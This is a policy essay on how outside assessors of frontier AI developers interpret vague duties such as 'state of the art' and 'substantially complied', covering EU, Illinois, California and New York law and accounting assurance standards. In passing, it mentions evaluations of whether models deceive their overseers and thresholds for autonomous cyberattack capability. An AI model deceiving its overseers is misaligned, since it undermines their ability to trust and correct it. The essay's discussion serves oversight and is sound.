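# How private assessors decide what vague AI safety rules require

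## Who assesses AI developers, and what makes a safety duty vague

The European Union's AI Act requires every company that offers one of the most capable general-purpose AI models in Europe to test it. Under *Article 55*, the company must evaluate its model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" and attack the model to find ways it could cause large-scale harm. The European Commission has had the power to enforce this since August 2, 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Three weeks after the Commission's power took effect, its AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler).

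Suppose a developer hires an outside firm to check whether it has met the duty. The developer's records show that its staff gave the model two hundred hacking exercises, with ordinary prompts and one attempt at each. That may be enough, or a tester working at the state of the art might have given the model better tools and fifty attempts at each. The firm can count the exercises without knowing whether they were enough, but it cannot report that the developer complied until somebody decides what the duty requires.

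Official guidance only partly defines what the Act requires. Until European standards bodies publish a formal standard, the Act lets developers rely on a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission released in July 2025. Researchers at CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, described its safety chapter as the clearest account to date of what the EU expects. The glossary in the Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology "that goes beyond best practice". It defines best practice as whatever the providers of such models accept as best. An assessor who follows these definitions therefore has to look beyond what the leading companies already accept, but nobody has specified how far. The Future Society's *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose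 AI Risk Management* (2026), a policy memo from a nonprofit, lists the questions that the Act and the Code leave unanswered: what makes a practice state of the art, who must have a say in deciding that, and how to settle competing claims.

"State of the art" is an open term, a phrase in a legal duty that does not by itself specify what anyone must do. Many terms in AI law are not open. California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, counts a model as a frontier model if its training used more than 10^26 computing operations, and anyone with the computing records can check that. It also requires large developers to publish how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices", which is an open term because no record establishes what those practices are.

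### The assessors

An assessor is any private body outside the developer that tests the developer's models or checks its compliance. The best-known assessors in AI are small research organisations. METR, a nonprofit, measures how far models can work on their own, and Apollo Research, which also began as a nonprofit, tests whether models deceive the people overseeing them. Accounting firms have long-established rules about evidence, independence and the wording of reports, but much less experience testing models, for example by trying to get them to write malware. Certifiers are a third group. Underwriters Laboratories, for instance, tests consumer products, and manufacturers pay for its certificate because some buyers avoid products without one.

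States are starting to organise this market. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an October 2026 overview by the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, describes a California law that creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering AI audits. Virginia has told a legislative commission to work out how the state might license "independent verification organizations", which are officially approved private assessors. Illinois already requires frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year, although Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, says the profession needed to do these audits does not exist.

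Governments also test models. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have examined models before release, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers fixed safety problems those tests found. The EU's AI Office has stronger powers behind it, since the Commission can fine a developer and restrict its model's access to the market. A private assessor has no such powers. It sees what its contract lets it see, and if the developer ignores its findings, it can publish them where the contract allows or stop working with the developer.

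Governments lack people to assess AI developers. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported 36 staff in the EU's evaluation unit just before enforcement began. Brundage and colleagues argue that most governments struggle to build and keep the necessary expertise, so private auditors should do the assessments while public authorities set minimum requirements and punish negligence. The argument is plausible, but some of the paper's contributors have an interest in it because they work for METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, all of which might do those assessments.

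The EU's code creates some of the demand for independent evaluators. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), companies that sign the code must bring in qualified independent evaluators unless the model is comparably safe to one with a proven record, or they cannot find evaluators after reasonable efforts. The European Commission's glossary counts an evaluator as independent only if it has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. A firm whose income comes from developers' fees may have to decide for itself whether it depends financially on any one of them.

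### Testing a model, auditing a company, certifying a product

*Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a survey of the field for the Center for Democracy & Technology, found that people use "audit", "evaluation", "red-teaming" (attacking a system to find its weak points) and "assurance" almost interchangeably. The activities these words describe differ a good deal.

Evaluating a model means finding out what it can do, or what it tends to do. An evaluator might set it a series of break-in exercises and report that it solved 60% of them. Auditing a company's compliance means comparing what the company did with what it had to do. The auditor reads policies and meeting records, interviews staff, and asks whether the company responded to that 60% as the law or its own published policy required. Certifying a product means declaring that one particular product, say a customer-service agent that runs on the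 model, meets a listed standard, so that buyers can rely on the certificate without studying the tests. (Usage varies even among specialists. Brundage and colleagues use "frontier AI auditing" for checks on a company's claims together with evaluation of its systems and practices.)

An evaluator can publish a score such as 60% without drawing a conclusion from it. An auditor or certifier must give the client a conclusion, so an undefined word in the standard is a problem from the start. Evaluators still have to choose the exercises and decide what score is alarming. Bogen recommends that they define a worrying result before they run the test. Otherwise, they can easily see the score first and then decide that it is acceptable.

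AI systems are also hard to certify because developers keep adjusting a model and the software around it after release. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding can therefore become misleading within days or weeks. They want every finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to expire when those conditions no longer apply.

### Criteria and assurance levels

Criteria are the specific definitions, tests and thresholds an assessor uses to judge a developer. Financial auditors use accounting standards that others have already written, but an AI assessor often has to find or build the criteria. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, shows what a usable criterion looks like. Its August 2025 text starts with the broad concern that a model could carry out damaging cyberattacks by itself as cheaply as human experts could.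 It then sets a threshold, which a model meets if it can solve, with 50% reliability, offensive cyber challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. An assessor can test whether a model meets this threshold, even if they disagree with the choice of eight hours.

The assurance level is how much confidence the assessor's conclusion should give the reader. Accountants use two levels. For reasonable assurance, the higher one, they gather enough evidence to affirm that the company met the criteria in every respect that matters. For limited assurance, they do less work and conclude only that nothing came to their attention to suggest that the company had failed to meet them.

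To check compliance with a duty to report safety incidents, an assessor giving limited assurance might interview the head of security, read the incident log and look for anything unusual. To give reasonable assurance, the assessor would probably also trace a sample of entries back to the raw system records and search those records for incidents missing from the log, but the resulting opinion still would not guarantee compliance.

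Brundage and colleagues propose a four-level scale for AI audits, based on how much the auditor takes on trust. At the first level, which they regard as the peak of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. At the second, the auditor has more access to non-public information and examines the whole company. They recommend this level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At the fourth, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. In January 2026, they judged the third and fourth levels not yet feasible.

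More evidence does not make a vague criterion clearer. An assessor can be almost certain that a developer ran two hundred exercises and still not know whether that was enough to meet the criterion.

### Why legislators leave terms open

Legislators sometimes write the measurements into the law. New York City's Local Law 144 requires independent audits of automated hiring tools against a specific measure of bias. In *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, a 2025 talk to AI researchers and policy staff, Bogen credited the law with producing results that people can compare across organisations. She also thought it poorly suited to catching new forms of discrimination, and noted that people still dispute whether the chosen measure reveals much.

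The usual argument against writing fixed measurements into frontier AI rules is that the technology changes too quickly. California's legislators wrote into SB 53 that the frontier is "rapidly evolving", and The Future Society describes phrases such as "best practices" and "state of the art" as "dynamic references", which let expectations rise without a formal revision of the text. But with such phrases, a developer cannot know in advance what will count, and two competent assessors may reach opposite conclusions about the same company. Someone also has to update what a dynamic reference requires. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI regulation, argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the California law "lacks updateability". The statute has a state department recommend each year whether to change the definitions of who and what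 the law covers. The group wants a federal law to let agencies set standards and hold companies to them.

Legislators also leave terms open because they do not know what to write. SB 53's findings refer to leveraging "industry expertise". An earlier version of the bill would have required annual outside audits, starting only in 2030 so that what the California State Assembly's committee analysis called the "nascent industry of AI auditors" had time to grow. The developer duties in the enacted law include no such audit. When legislators rely on industry knowledge, the companies being regulated supply much of the rule's content. If best practice is what providers accept, and every leading provider skips an expensive test, skipping it is consistent with best practice. The Future Society's memo proposes that the wider expert community, not just the providers, validate any claim that a practice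 is state of the art.

Politics may also help keep safety duties vague. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a more ambitious California bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Amendments also weakened SB 53 before it became law. According to a California Legislature analysis, they cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million and took risk assessments of internally used models out of public view. These changes are good evidence of bargaining, but they don't prove that anyone left "best practices" undefined to win a vote. Still, it is easier to agree on a phrase that each side can read in its own way. The disagreement then returns when an unelected assessor has to interpret the phrase. Meanwhile, the public may think the legislature has dealt with the problem. Bogen describes the result as "checkbox exercises that provide false confidence".

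### What an assessor can do with an open term

One way to handle a vague requirement is to interpret it, which METR's template does in two ways. Where the EU code requires a description of a company's risk processes, METR writes "We interpret this requirement to include" the company's plans for meeting five particular commitments, and it cites the glossary entries that support this reading. METR chose the eight-hour cyber threshold without such support, and says that the code does not prescribe it and that developers are free to adopt something else. If an assessor's report mixed the two kinds of interpretation without marking them, readers could not tell the legislator's decisions from the assessor's.

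An assessor can instead adopt the developer's interpretation, and the laws make this easy. SB 53 requires each large developer to describe the capability thresholds it uses, and the EU code has each company define its own criteria for acceptable risk in its framework. The assessor then checks whether the company followed its own rules. This check is useful because companies can break their own rules, and SB 53 forbids large developers from making materially false statements about their compliance with them. But a developer that sets a lax threshold will pass. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to be able to define the metrics and criteria themselves, not just validate the ones a company has picked.

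The assessor can instead decline to reach a conclusion. It reports which tests the developer ran and the results, and states that it has no adequate basis for judging whether the tests reflected the state of the art. Accountants' professional standards similarly tell them to turn down an assurance engagement that lacks suitable criteria. Declining is honest and shows legislators exactly which words need clarifying. But it leaves the developer without the verdict it was paying for, and another firm may be willing to supply one.

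## Finding what the laws leave open

Before interpreting a vague word, adopting the developer's interpretation or declining to report, an assessor should check whether the law leaves that choice to them. The law may define the word in another section, or an official may have the power to define it later. To find out, the assessor should mark up the whole statute.

### How to mark up a statute

The assessor starts with the duties, which are usually the sentences containing "shall", and underlines any word on which two competent people could disagree after reading the same records. For example, the assessor would underline "adequacy" in a duty to review the adequacy of safeguards, but nothing in a duty to publish a model's release date.

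The definitions come next, and they can narrow a word while leaving part of it open. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, signed in July 2026, sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. But the risk must also be "foreseeable and material", and the Act defines neither word.

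The assessor then looks for anyone with the power to fill the gaps. Legislators usually grant it with verbs such as "adopt", "designate", "establish" and "prescribe". The assessor also checks what follows the verb, because an agency that may prescribe a registration form cannot use that power to decide what an audit must cover. The enforcement section matters too, because an attorney general has to interpret a word before suing over it, as does a judge before ruling.

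The last entry in the markup is the default, the party that decides if no official does. This is usually the developer, which interprets the rule when it writes its safety policy. The assessor then accepts or rejects that interpretation.

All this depends on having the right text, because legislators amend bills until the final days and summaries often lag behind. In mid-September, GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a page on a bill-tracking site, still summarised a new California law as creating a state commission. The enacted text, further down the same page, has no provision for one.

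### The Illinois audit clause

The Illinois Act is the best one to examine in detail because its auditors must give a verdict. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins, says the audit duty has "no analog in California or New York law".

Section 10(d) requires large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million including affiliates, to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with Section 10. The duty begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

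So the rest of Section 10 determines what the auditor examines. A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework covering ten topics, and review it every year. It must also publish a report with each new model and summarize for the state the risks from models it uses internally. It must not make materially false statements about any of this. Other sections require developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours and to protect whistleblowers. The audit doesn't cover those duties unless the developer has written them into its framework.

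Some of Section 10 is easy to check. A developer that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. An auditor can count the days, but must first decide whether the change is "material". The legislators openly left other choices to the developer. The framework must cover the "thresholds used by the large frontier developer" to identify dangerous capabilities, but the Act sets no upper limit on those thresholds.

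The list opens by requiring the framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each topic, including "industry-consensus best practices" and the adequacy of its safeguards. On a narrow reading, a developer complies by describing an approach and then following it, however minimal the approach is. On a broader reading, a developer that ignores an established practice has not approached the topic of incorporating best practices at all. Only an auditor who takes the broader reading has to decide what the industry's consensus is before reporting.

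The auditor must work in a way "consistent with" **"generally accepted auditing standards and best practices."** To an American accountant, "generally accepted auditing standards" means the profession's rules for auditing financial statements, including those on planning, evidence and reporting. But the legislators named no standard-setter and did not reserve the work for accountants, so the phrase could also mean whatever auditing standards people in the field widely accept.

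AI may not yet have an established auditing profession. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) quotes a letter in which the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and other trade associations called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" and complained that it lacked standard audit procedures. The associations were opposing a bill, but Bramwell, who was not, also concluded that the profession Illinois needs does not yet exist.

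On either reading, the phrase governs how the auditor works and gives no criteria for the developer. An auditor can plan the job well, sample the records properly and document every step without learning which safety practices the industry agrees on. "Best practices" also changes meaning within Section 10. It refers to practices for making models safe in subsection (a), for disclosing information about them in (c), and for auditing in (d). The three meanings need separate entries in the markup.

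The auditor must have **"demonstrated competence,"** "including experience employing or contracting with individuals" who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. An accounting firm can therefore qualify by bringing in outside specialists. The Act sets no minimum number of specialists or level of expertise, and it doesn't require the auditor to demonstrate competence to anyone in particular. It also creates no licence or register for these auditors. In practice, the developer judges a firm's competence when it picks the firm, and the firm judges its own when it accepts the job. The Attorney General could later argue that the firm was unqualified and that the developer therefore never obtained the audit the Act requires. The penalty for that is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

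The auditor's report must describe whether the developer has **"substantially complied."** Suppose a developer published a framework on all ten topics and followed it for two models, but released a third model three weeks before finishing the risk assessment that the framework required. One auditor might conclude that the developer had substantially complied because it had performed nearly all of its duties. Another might reply that the point of the framework is to assess models before release, and that a developer who fails to do so has not substantially complied. The Act does not assign weights to the duties that would settle the disagreement.

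The next paragraph of the Act makes this harder by also requiring the report to describe any "material deviations", explain them and recommend improvements. The Act leaves open whether a developer with a material deviation can still have substantially complied. If any material deviation rules out substantial compliance, an auditor who calls the late assessment material cannot give a favourable verdict. If substantial compliance is an overall judgement, the auditor can give a favourable verdict and list the late assessment as an exception.

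A markup should also record what is missing. The Act does not specify an assurance level, so an auditor could offer reasonable or limited assurance, and a reader who sees only "substantially complied" would not know which. The Act also does not specify the period the audit covers. This will matter immediately, because the framework and audit duties begin on the same day. An auditor who starts work in January 2028 will have almost no record of compliance with the framework to examine.

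The Act requires the report to describe the audit's methodology. A careful auditor could use that description to state how it interpreted each term the Act leaves open, although nothing requires it to do so.

### Whether an Illinois agency can define these terms

No provision of the Act gives any agency the power to define them, although several clauses appear to at first.

The Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security administers most of the Act. It must set up channels for reporting incidents and submitting risk summaries. It also prescribes the form of the disclosure statement that developers file each year and charges them for the cost of running the scheme. From January 1, 2029, it must send the Governor and the General Assembly an annual report with any recommended updates to the Act. That report would be a natural place to recommend a definition of "substantially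 complied," but the legislature would still have to amend the Act, and the audit duty will already have been in force for a year.

Section 17 comes closest. The agency must designate federal laws, regulations or guidance documents whose requirements are at least substantially equivalent to the Illinois ones, including a requirement for independent audits. A developer may then choose to follow a designated document, and Illinois treats the developer as complying with the state Act to the extent that it follows that document. If a federal body wrote detailed audit criteria, Illinois could in effect adopt them this way. The agency would still only decide whether the federal rules were equivalent, and could not write better ones. Congress has not yet passed a law that the agency could designate.

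Only the Attorney General can sue for the main penalties, and the Act gives nobody else a right to sue over violations. The Attorney General could publish guidance on how to read the audit clause, but the Act doesn't make such guidance binding. Nor does the Act protect developers who receive a favourable audit, so the Attorney General could sue a developer whose auditor had found substantial compliance. A judge would interpret that phrase only if the Attorney General sued.

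Two other bills in the Illinois General Assembly included provisions that the enacted Act lacks. *HB4705* combined third-party audits with rulemaking by the Attorney General. SB 3312, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, is easy to confuse with the enacted law, but it would have directed a state department to review definitions and standards and recommend updates. Without either provision, no official will give an auditor in 2028 an authoritative answer about the audit clause before the report is due.

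### Article 55 and the external evaluators in the EU code

European officials have more power to fill the gaps. Until there is a formal standard for Article 55, a developer that does not rely on the code of practice must show the European Commission that it complies by other adequate means. The Commission decides whether those means are adequate, and the EU's Court of Justice can review any fine the Commission imposes.

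A private firm that checks whether a developer complies with Article 55 is therefore predicting what the Commission would accept. The firm should label its conclusion as a prediction, even if it is a very good one.

The code's provisions on external evaluators contain a different kind of open term, one that determines whether an assessor gets involved at all. A company must bring in evaluators unless its model is comparably safe to another or its search for qualified evaluators fails. Someone must therefore judge who is qualified, what makes two models comparably safe, and how long a company must search. The company makes these judgements first. If it decides that its new model is comparably safe to the last one, no outsider tests the model, and only the Commission's AI Office is in a position to object.

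Comparable safety is the most troublesome of these. The exception lets a company skip an outside evaluation if its new model is comparably safe, but the company needs some evaluation to know that. If its own tests were weak, they could make the model look comparably safe, and the company would then skip the outside evaluation that might have caught the mistake.

When evaluators are involved, the code gives them a narrower job than Illinois gives its auditors. The evaluators test the model and report what they find, but they do not have to declare that the company complied with Article 55. They can therefore avoid interpreting "state of the art" if they describe their own methods fully.

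### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

Much of Section 10 of the Illinois law closely follows California's SB 53, including the requirement that a developer describe how it "approaches" industry-consensus best practices, so a reader can underline the same phrases in both. In California too, a court could interpret the phrase after the Attorney General sues, but no agency can define it beforehand. The state department that reviews SB 53's definitions each year can only recommend changes.

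California does not require anyone to give a verdict. Legislators dropped the annual audit from SB 53 that would have produced one. The enacted law requires a large developer's framework to describe its approach to "using third parties" to assess catastrophic risks, and its reports on new models to summarise how far third-party evaluators were involved. It is also unclear whether a developer could meet both duties by explaining that it uses none. Developers in California hire assessors voluntarily, and the contract can specify exactly which criteria apply.

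Published summaries of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act contradict each other on whether it requires audits. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) lists an annual independent audit among developers' duties. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* also lists audit obligations, with a start date of July 1, 2027. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the final version omits the audit.

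MultiState is right. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaces the whole article that the first version created. The new article takes effect on January 1, 2027, and does not require developers to hire an auditor. It mentions outside assessors twice, in requirements that a large developer describe its approach to using third parties to assess risk and report how involved third-party evaluators were with each new model.

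Hochul had complained that the first version of New York's law imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The replacement still does not define "industry consensus best practices", but it gives a new office in the Department of Financial Services the power to adopt rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed". That office could specify by regulation which practices count. No one in Illinois or California has that power.

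It is less certain whether the office could also bring back the audit. The office may consider extra reporting and publication requirements, but the examples in that clause all concern information that developers hand over or publish. A developer could reasonably argue that a duty to hire an auditor goes further, especially since the legislature removed such a duty.

The office, known as DIGIT, is new. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported its first full-time appointment in September. A new centre at Binghamton University, part of the state university system, is to evaluate advanced AI systems and work with DIGIT to review developers' frameworks, according to 張 (2026), in *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查*. The state plans to bring together more than 80 researchers there. The Attorney General, who can sue developers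 under the Act, announced a dedicated AI unit in November, according to EconoTimes (2026), in *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*.

Public employees in New York may therefore end up doing work that Illinois has left to private auditors. A private assessor in New York should still check for DIGIT regulations before every engagement, because a new rule could replace an interpretation the assessor used the year before.

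### SB 813, before and after the summer

California's SB 813, signed on September 9, 2026, provides for the state to designate assessors, which it calls independent verification organizations (IVOs). Before passing it, legislators considered three options for who would write the criteria.

CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which tracks the bill's versions, shows that the Attorney General would originally have designated private bodies to certify AI models. Each body would have submitted its own plan for keeping risk acceptable, and the Attorney General would have set minimum requirements for the plans. In court, a judge would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise.

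By July 2026, the bill assigned the writing of the criteria to a public body. The draft in the Assembly committee's analysis would have created a seven-member California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission, with members from AI businesses, academia, civil society, labour and accounting, along with the Attorney General or a designee. The commission would have written two tiers of standards for IVOs to apply. A minimum compliance standard would have covered what state law requires, and an advanced safety standard would have identified systems that substantially exceed it. The commission would have had to use "objective and clearly defined criteria" for the advanced tier.

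The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, supported this division of labour because a standing body could update the standards as the technology changed. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could have the expertise to judge standards for medicine, finance, infrastructure and everything else that uses AI. It also pointed out that the bill did not specify whether the commission had to follow the state's normal rulemaking procedure, with public comment and court review. The objection about procedure was the better one, because working groups could have supplied the expertise, as the committee's analysis suggested, but would not have settled what legal force the standards had.

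The enacted law has no commission or tiers. By January 1, 2028, the Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for designating IVOs. These cover the assessor itself, including its technical staff, independence and management of conflicts of interest. Each applicant for designation supplies the criteria for AI systems by submitting the "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies" it proposes to use. The definition of an IVO changed to match: the July version described an auditor with expertise in whether systems exceed minimum requirements, while the enacted law describes one with expertise in assessing risks and "identifying the metrics and methodologies" for doing so.

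The agency keeps some influence. It can refuse to designate an applicant whose methods look weak, and it must convene working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. Designated IVOs must also send it summaries of their standards and methods every year. But rejecting weak methods doesn't determine which method IVOs should use, so the agency could designate two IVOs that measure the same risk in incompatible ways.

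The final text also has traces of the old design. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit performed "in accordance with a standard identified under this chapter" counts as relevant evidence but does not decide the case. In July, that clause referred to standards the commission had published. Now the agency only has to "identify and consider" existing standards while it decides whom to designate. A court may have to decide whether considering a standard is enough to make it one "identified under this chapter".

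Under the law, nobody has to hire an IVO to develop or deploy AI in California, and the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary. A developer that dislikes one IVO's benchmarks can choose another IVO or use none at all. AB 1405, signed the same day, creates the separate register of AI auditors.

### Proposals that would fill the gaps differently

Federal lawmakers have considered giving a government body more of the work. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, would have a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation license IVOs. According to the Assembly committee, the center would set their qualifications and standards of practice and could suspend or revoke their licences. Large frontier developers would have to hire a licensed IVO twice a year.

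The center's standards for developers, though, would be voluntary. The IVO would check compliance with the Act and also assess the "adequacy" of the developer's framework, policies and risk monitoring. Assessing adequacy is a broader task than an auditor has in Illinois, where the auditor can take the narrow reading and check only whether the developer followed its own framework. An IVO could use the center's standards to judge adequacy, but a developer could object that it was never required to meet them.

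Trahan's FRONTIER Act is also not law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), it would create a regulator in the Commerce Department but set no binding federal safety standards. If so, evaluators working under it would still need to get their criteria elsewhere.

Several states are at an earlier stage. Connecticut has a pilot programme under its SB 5, and Ohio has an IVO proposal, HB 628. TechNet, which opposed SB 813, told the California committee that these schemes came from different processes and relied on different assumptions, so a company operating across state lines could face conflicting sets of best practices. TechNet represents companies that want fewer rules, but the risk is real if each state's assessors use their own criteria. Virginia's legislative commission is still studying how licensing might work. The state could have a public body set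 the criteria, as California's July draft did, or leave them to the applicants, as the final law does.

The table brings the entries together. "None in advance" means that no official can issue a binding definition before a dispute reaches court.

| Law or proposal | Open term | Official interpreter | Assessor's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, Section 10(d) | "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" | None in advance; a court if the Attorney General sues | Chooses the auditing standards and describes its methodology |
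| Illinois, Section 10(d) | "demonstrated competence" | None in advance; a court if the Attorney General sues | Judges its own competence after the developer selects it |
| Illinois, Section 10(d) | "substantially complied" | None in advance; a court if the Attorney General sues | Must report a verdict |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | "state of the art" | The Commission, subject to the Court of Justice; standards bodies once they publish a standard | Predicts what the Commission would accept |
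| EU code of practice | Who is qualified; which models are comparably safe | The Commission's AI Office | Tests the model, unless the company relies on an exception |
| California, SB 53 | "industry-consensus best practices" | None in advance; a court if the Attorney General sues | None required; works under contract if a developer hires it |
| New York, RAISE Act | "industry consensus best practices" | DIGIT, by regulation; a court if the Attorney General sues | None required; must follow any DIGIT rule |
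| California, SB 813 | Which metrics and methods suffice | The Government Operations Agency, when it designates IVOs | Proposes its own metrics and methods; no developer has to hire it |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | "adequacy" of the developer's framework | A federal center, through voluntary standards and licensing | Checks compliance and judges adequacy twice a year |

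## Choosing whose criteria to apply

After the markup, the assessor has a list of terms that no official will define before the report is due. The assessor needs criteria for each term and can take them from the developer, a standards body or a regulator's guidance, or write their own.

The choice of criteria can decide whether a developer passes. In the example of the two hundred hacking exercises, one attempt at each may be enough under the developer's policy, while an assessor may want fifty. A standards body might have settled on ten, and a regulator might have advised testers to try as hard as a determined attacker would. With the same records, the developer passes by its own criteria and probably fails by the other three.

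### Four sources of criteria

A developer's own criteria are the easiest to use. The developer knows its systems, its staff have usually already kept records of how it meets the criteria, and an assessor can check those records without arguing about what the law means. But a company can choose criteria it knows it will meet, and its competitors can choose different ones, so two favourable reports may not be comparable.

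An assessor that writes its own criteria removes that advantage and can apply the same test to every client. But nobody gave it the power to decide what a statute means, and it would both set the standard and judge whether the developer meets it. The developer may not learn what the assessor expects until the assessment has begun. An assessor with demanding criteria may also lose clients to one with easier criteria.

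Standards bodies bring experts together to agree on criteria. According to ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, an assessor can presume that established criteria are suitable if they are relevant to readers' needs and nothing suggests otherwise. Criteria are established if a law prescribes them or a recognised body of experts issues them through a transparent process. But standards take time to write, as the wait for one on Article 55 shows, and they can be too general. ICAEW warns that an assessor cannot use even ISO/IEC 27001, a widely used information security standard, until someone has turned it into specific objectives for the company being assessed. The company or the assessor usually writes those objectives.

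A regulator has the public authority that developers and assessors lack, and its criteria can apply to every company. But it may not have the technical staff to write good criteria, or it may want to see some audits before it writes them, and an assessor with a deadline cannot wait.

### The accountants' test for suitable criteria

The IAASB's international standard *Assurance Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (ISAE 3000) gives the assurance profession a test for criteria from any source. Before accepting a job, an assessor must determine that the criteria are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Readers of the report must also be able to see the criteria.

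Suppose a developer proposes, as its criterion for cyber testing, that staff run a fixed set of hacking exercises before each release, with ten attempts at each, using the tools that ordinary customers get.

According to ICAEW's guidance, relevant criteria lead to conclusions that help readers make decisions. A reader who wants to know whether the model could help criminals can learn from its success rate on realistic exercises, but learns very little from the number of hours staff spent on them. The guidance describes complete criteria as those that leave out no relevant factor that could affect the conclusion. The developer's proposal is probably incomplete, because attackers can build better tools than ordinary customers get.

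Reliable criteria let similarly qualified assessors reach reasonably consistent results. "Ten attempts" is a reliable criterion, unlike "adequate attempts". Neutral criteria lead to conclusions free from bias. If the developer settled on ten after discovering that the model began to succeed at thirty, the criterion is biased even if staff follow it carefully. Understandable criteria produce conclusions that readers will interpret in much the same way, so the report would have to explain that "passed" means ten attempts with ordinary tools. To make the criteria available, the assessor can print them in the report or point to a published copy.

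ICAEW suggests a quick check for laws, which is to ask whether two materially different accounts of the same facts could both count as "properly prepared" under the law. If they could, the law is probably too vague to serve as the criteria by itself. Article 55 fails this check if one developer can describe a single attempt as state-of-the-art testing and another can describe fifty attempts the same way. The Illinois reference to industry-consensus best practices also fails on the broader reading. Offering limited assurance does not help, because the suitability of criteria does not depend on the assurance level.

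Under ISAE 3000, an assessor that finds the criteria unsuitable must discuss the problem with the client. If they cannot fix it, the assessor must refuse the job unless a law requires it to accept. An assessor that accepts for that reason may not claim to have followed the standard. An assessor that discovers the problem after starting work must consider withdrawing. If it continues, it must qualify its conclusion, give an adverse one or issue a disclaimer, which states that it cannot reach a conclusion.

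ICAEW's remedy for a vague law is to have management write a "basis of preparation", which explains how it has applied the law to its business and why. The assessor's opinion then refers to both the law and this document. Readers can see how the company interpreted the law, but the company still chooses the interpretation. A lenient threshold can be precise, easy to understand and public. To reject it, an assessor would have to argue that it is irrelevant, incomplete or biased, and ICAEW leaves the relative importance of the five characteristics to professional judgement.

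### The European rules for platform audits

The fullest public record of assessors making this choice comes from audits of social media, online shops and search engines. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires services with at least 45 million users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. Many of its duties are as vague as those in AI laws. Platforms must handle users' complaints in a "timely" manner, suspend people who "frequently" post manifestly illegal content, and take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against risks to society. Auditors must reach a conclusion on each duty and attach their contracts to their reports, which the platforms then publish.

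In May 2023 the European Commission published a draft of more detailed audit rules for comment and received 44 replies. According to the explanatory memorandum to *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 20.10.2023* (2023), auditing organisations said they would struggle to set criteria independently if no one, including the platforms, supplied benchmarks. They worried that results would not be comparable and that setting the criteria might compromise their independence.

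The audit firm Mazars (2023) wanted the Commission or an independent body to write common criteria as soon as practical. It thought auditors should use each platform's own criteria until then. It also suggested limited assurance for the first year, while everyone worked out what the criteria meant.

CCIA Europe, a trade association of internet and communications companies, argued in its *Feedback on the Digital Services Act's Draft Delegated Regulation* (2023) that the Commission could not ask auditors to define the criteria for compliance. It said professional standards let auditors assess compliance with the law but not give legal advice. It proposed that the first reports cover only duties with a yes-or-no answer, and that auditors take on the others as regulators and courts clarified them. Its example of a professional standard was the International Professional Practices Framework, which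 is for internal auditors, so the example is weak evidence of what an independent outside auditor may do.

According to Verfassungsblog's *Auditing Platforms under the Digital Services Act*, the six largest accounting networks in Europe also objected, warning that audits could become subjective and hard to compare, either because no benchmarks existed or because platforms would develop their own. The criticism was fair, but answering it required common criteria from a regulator or a standards body, and neither had any ready.

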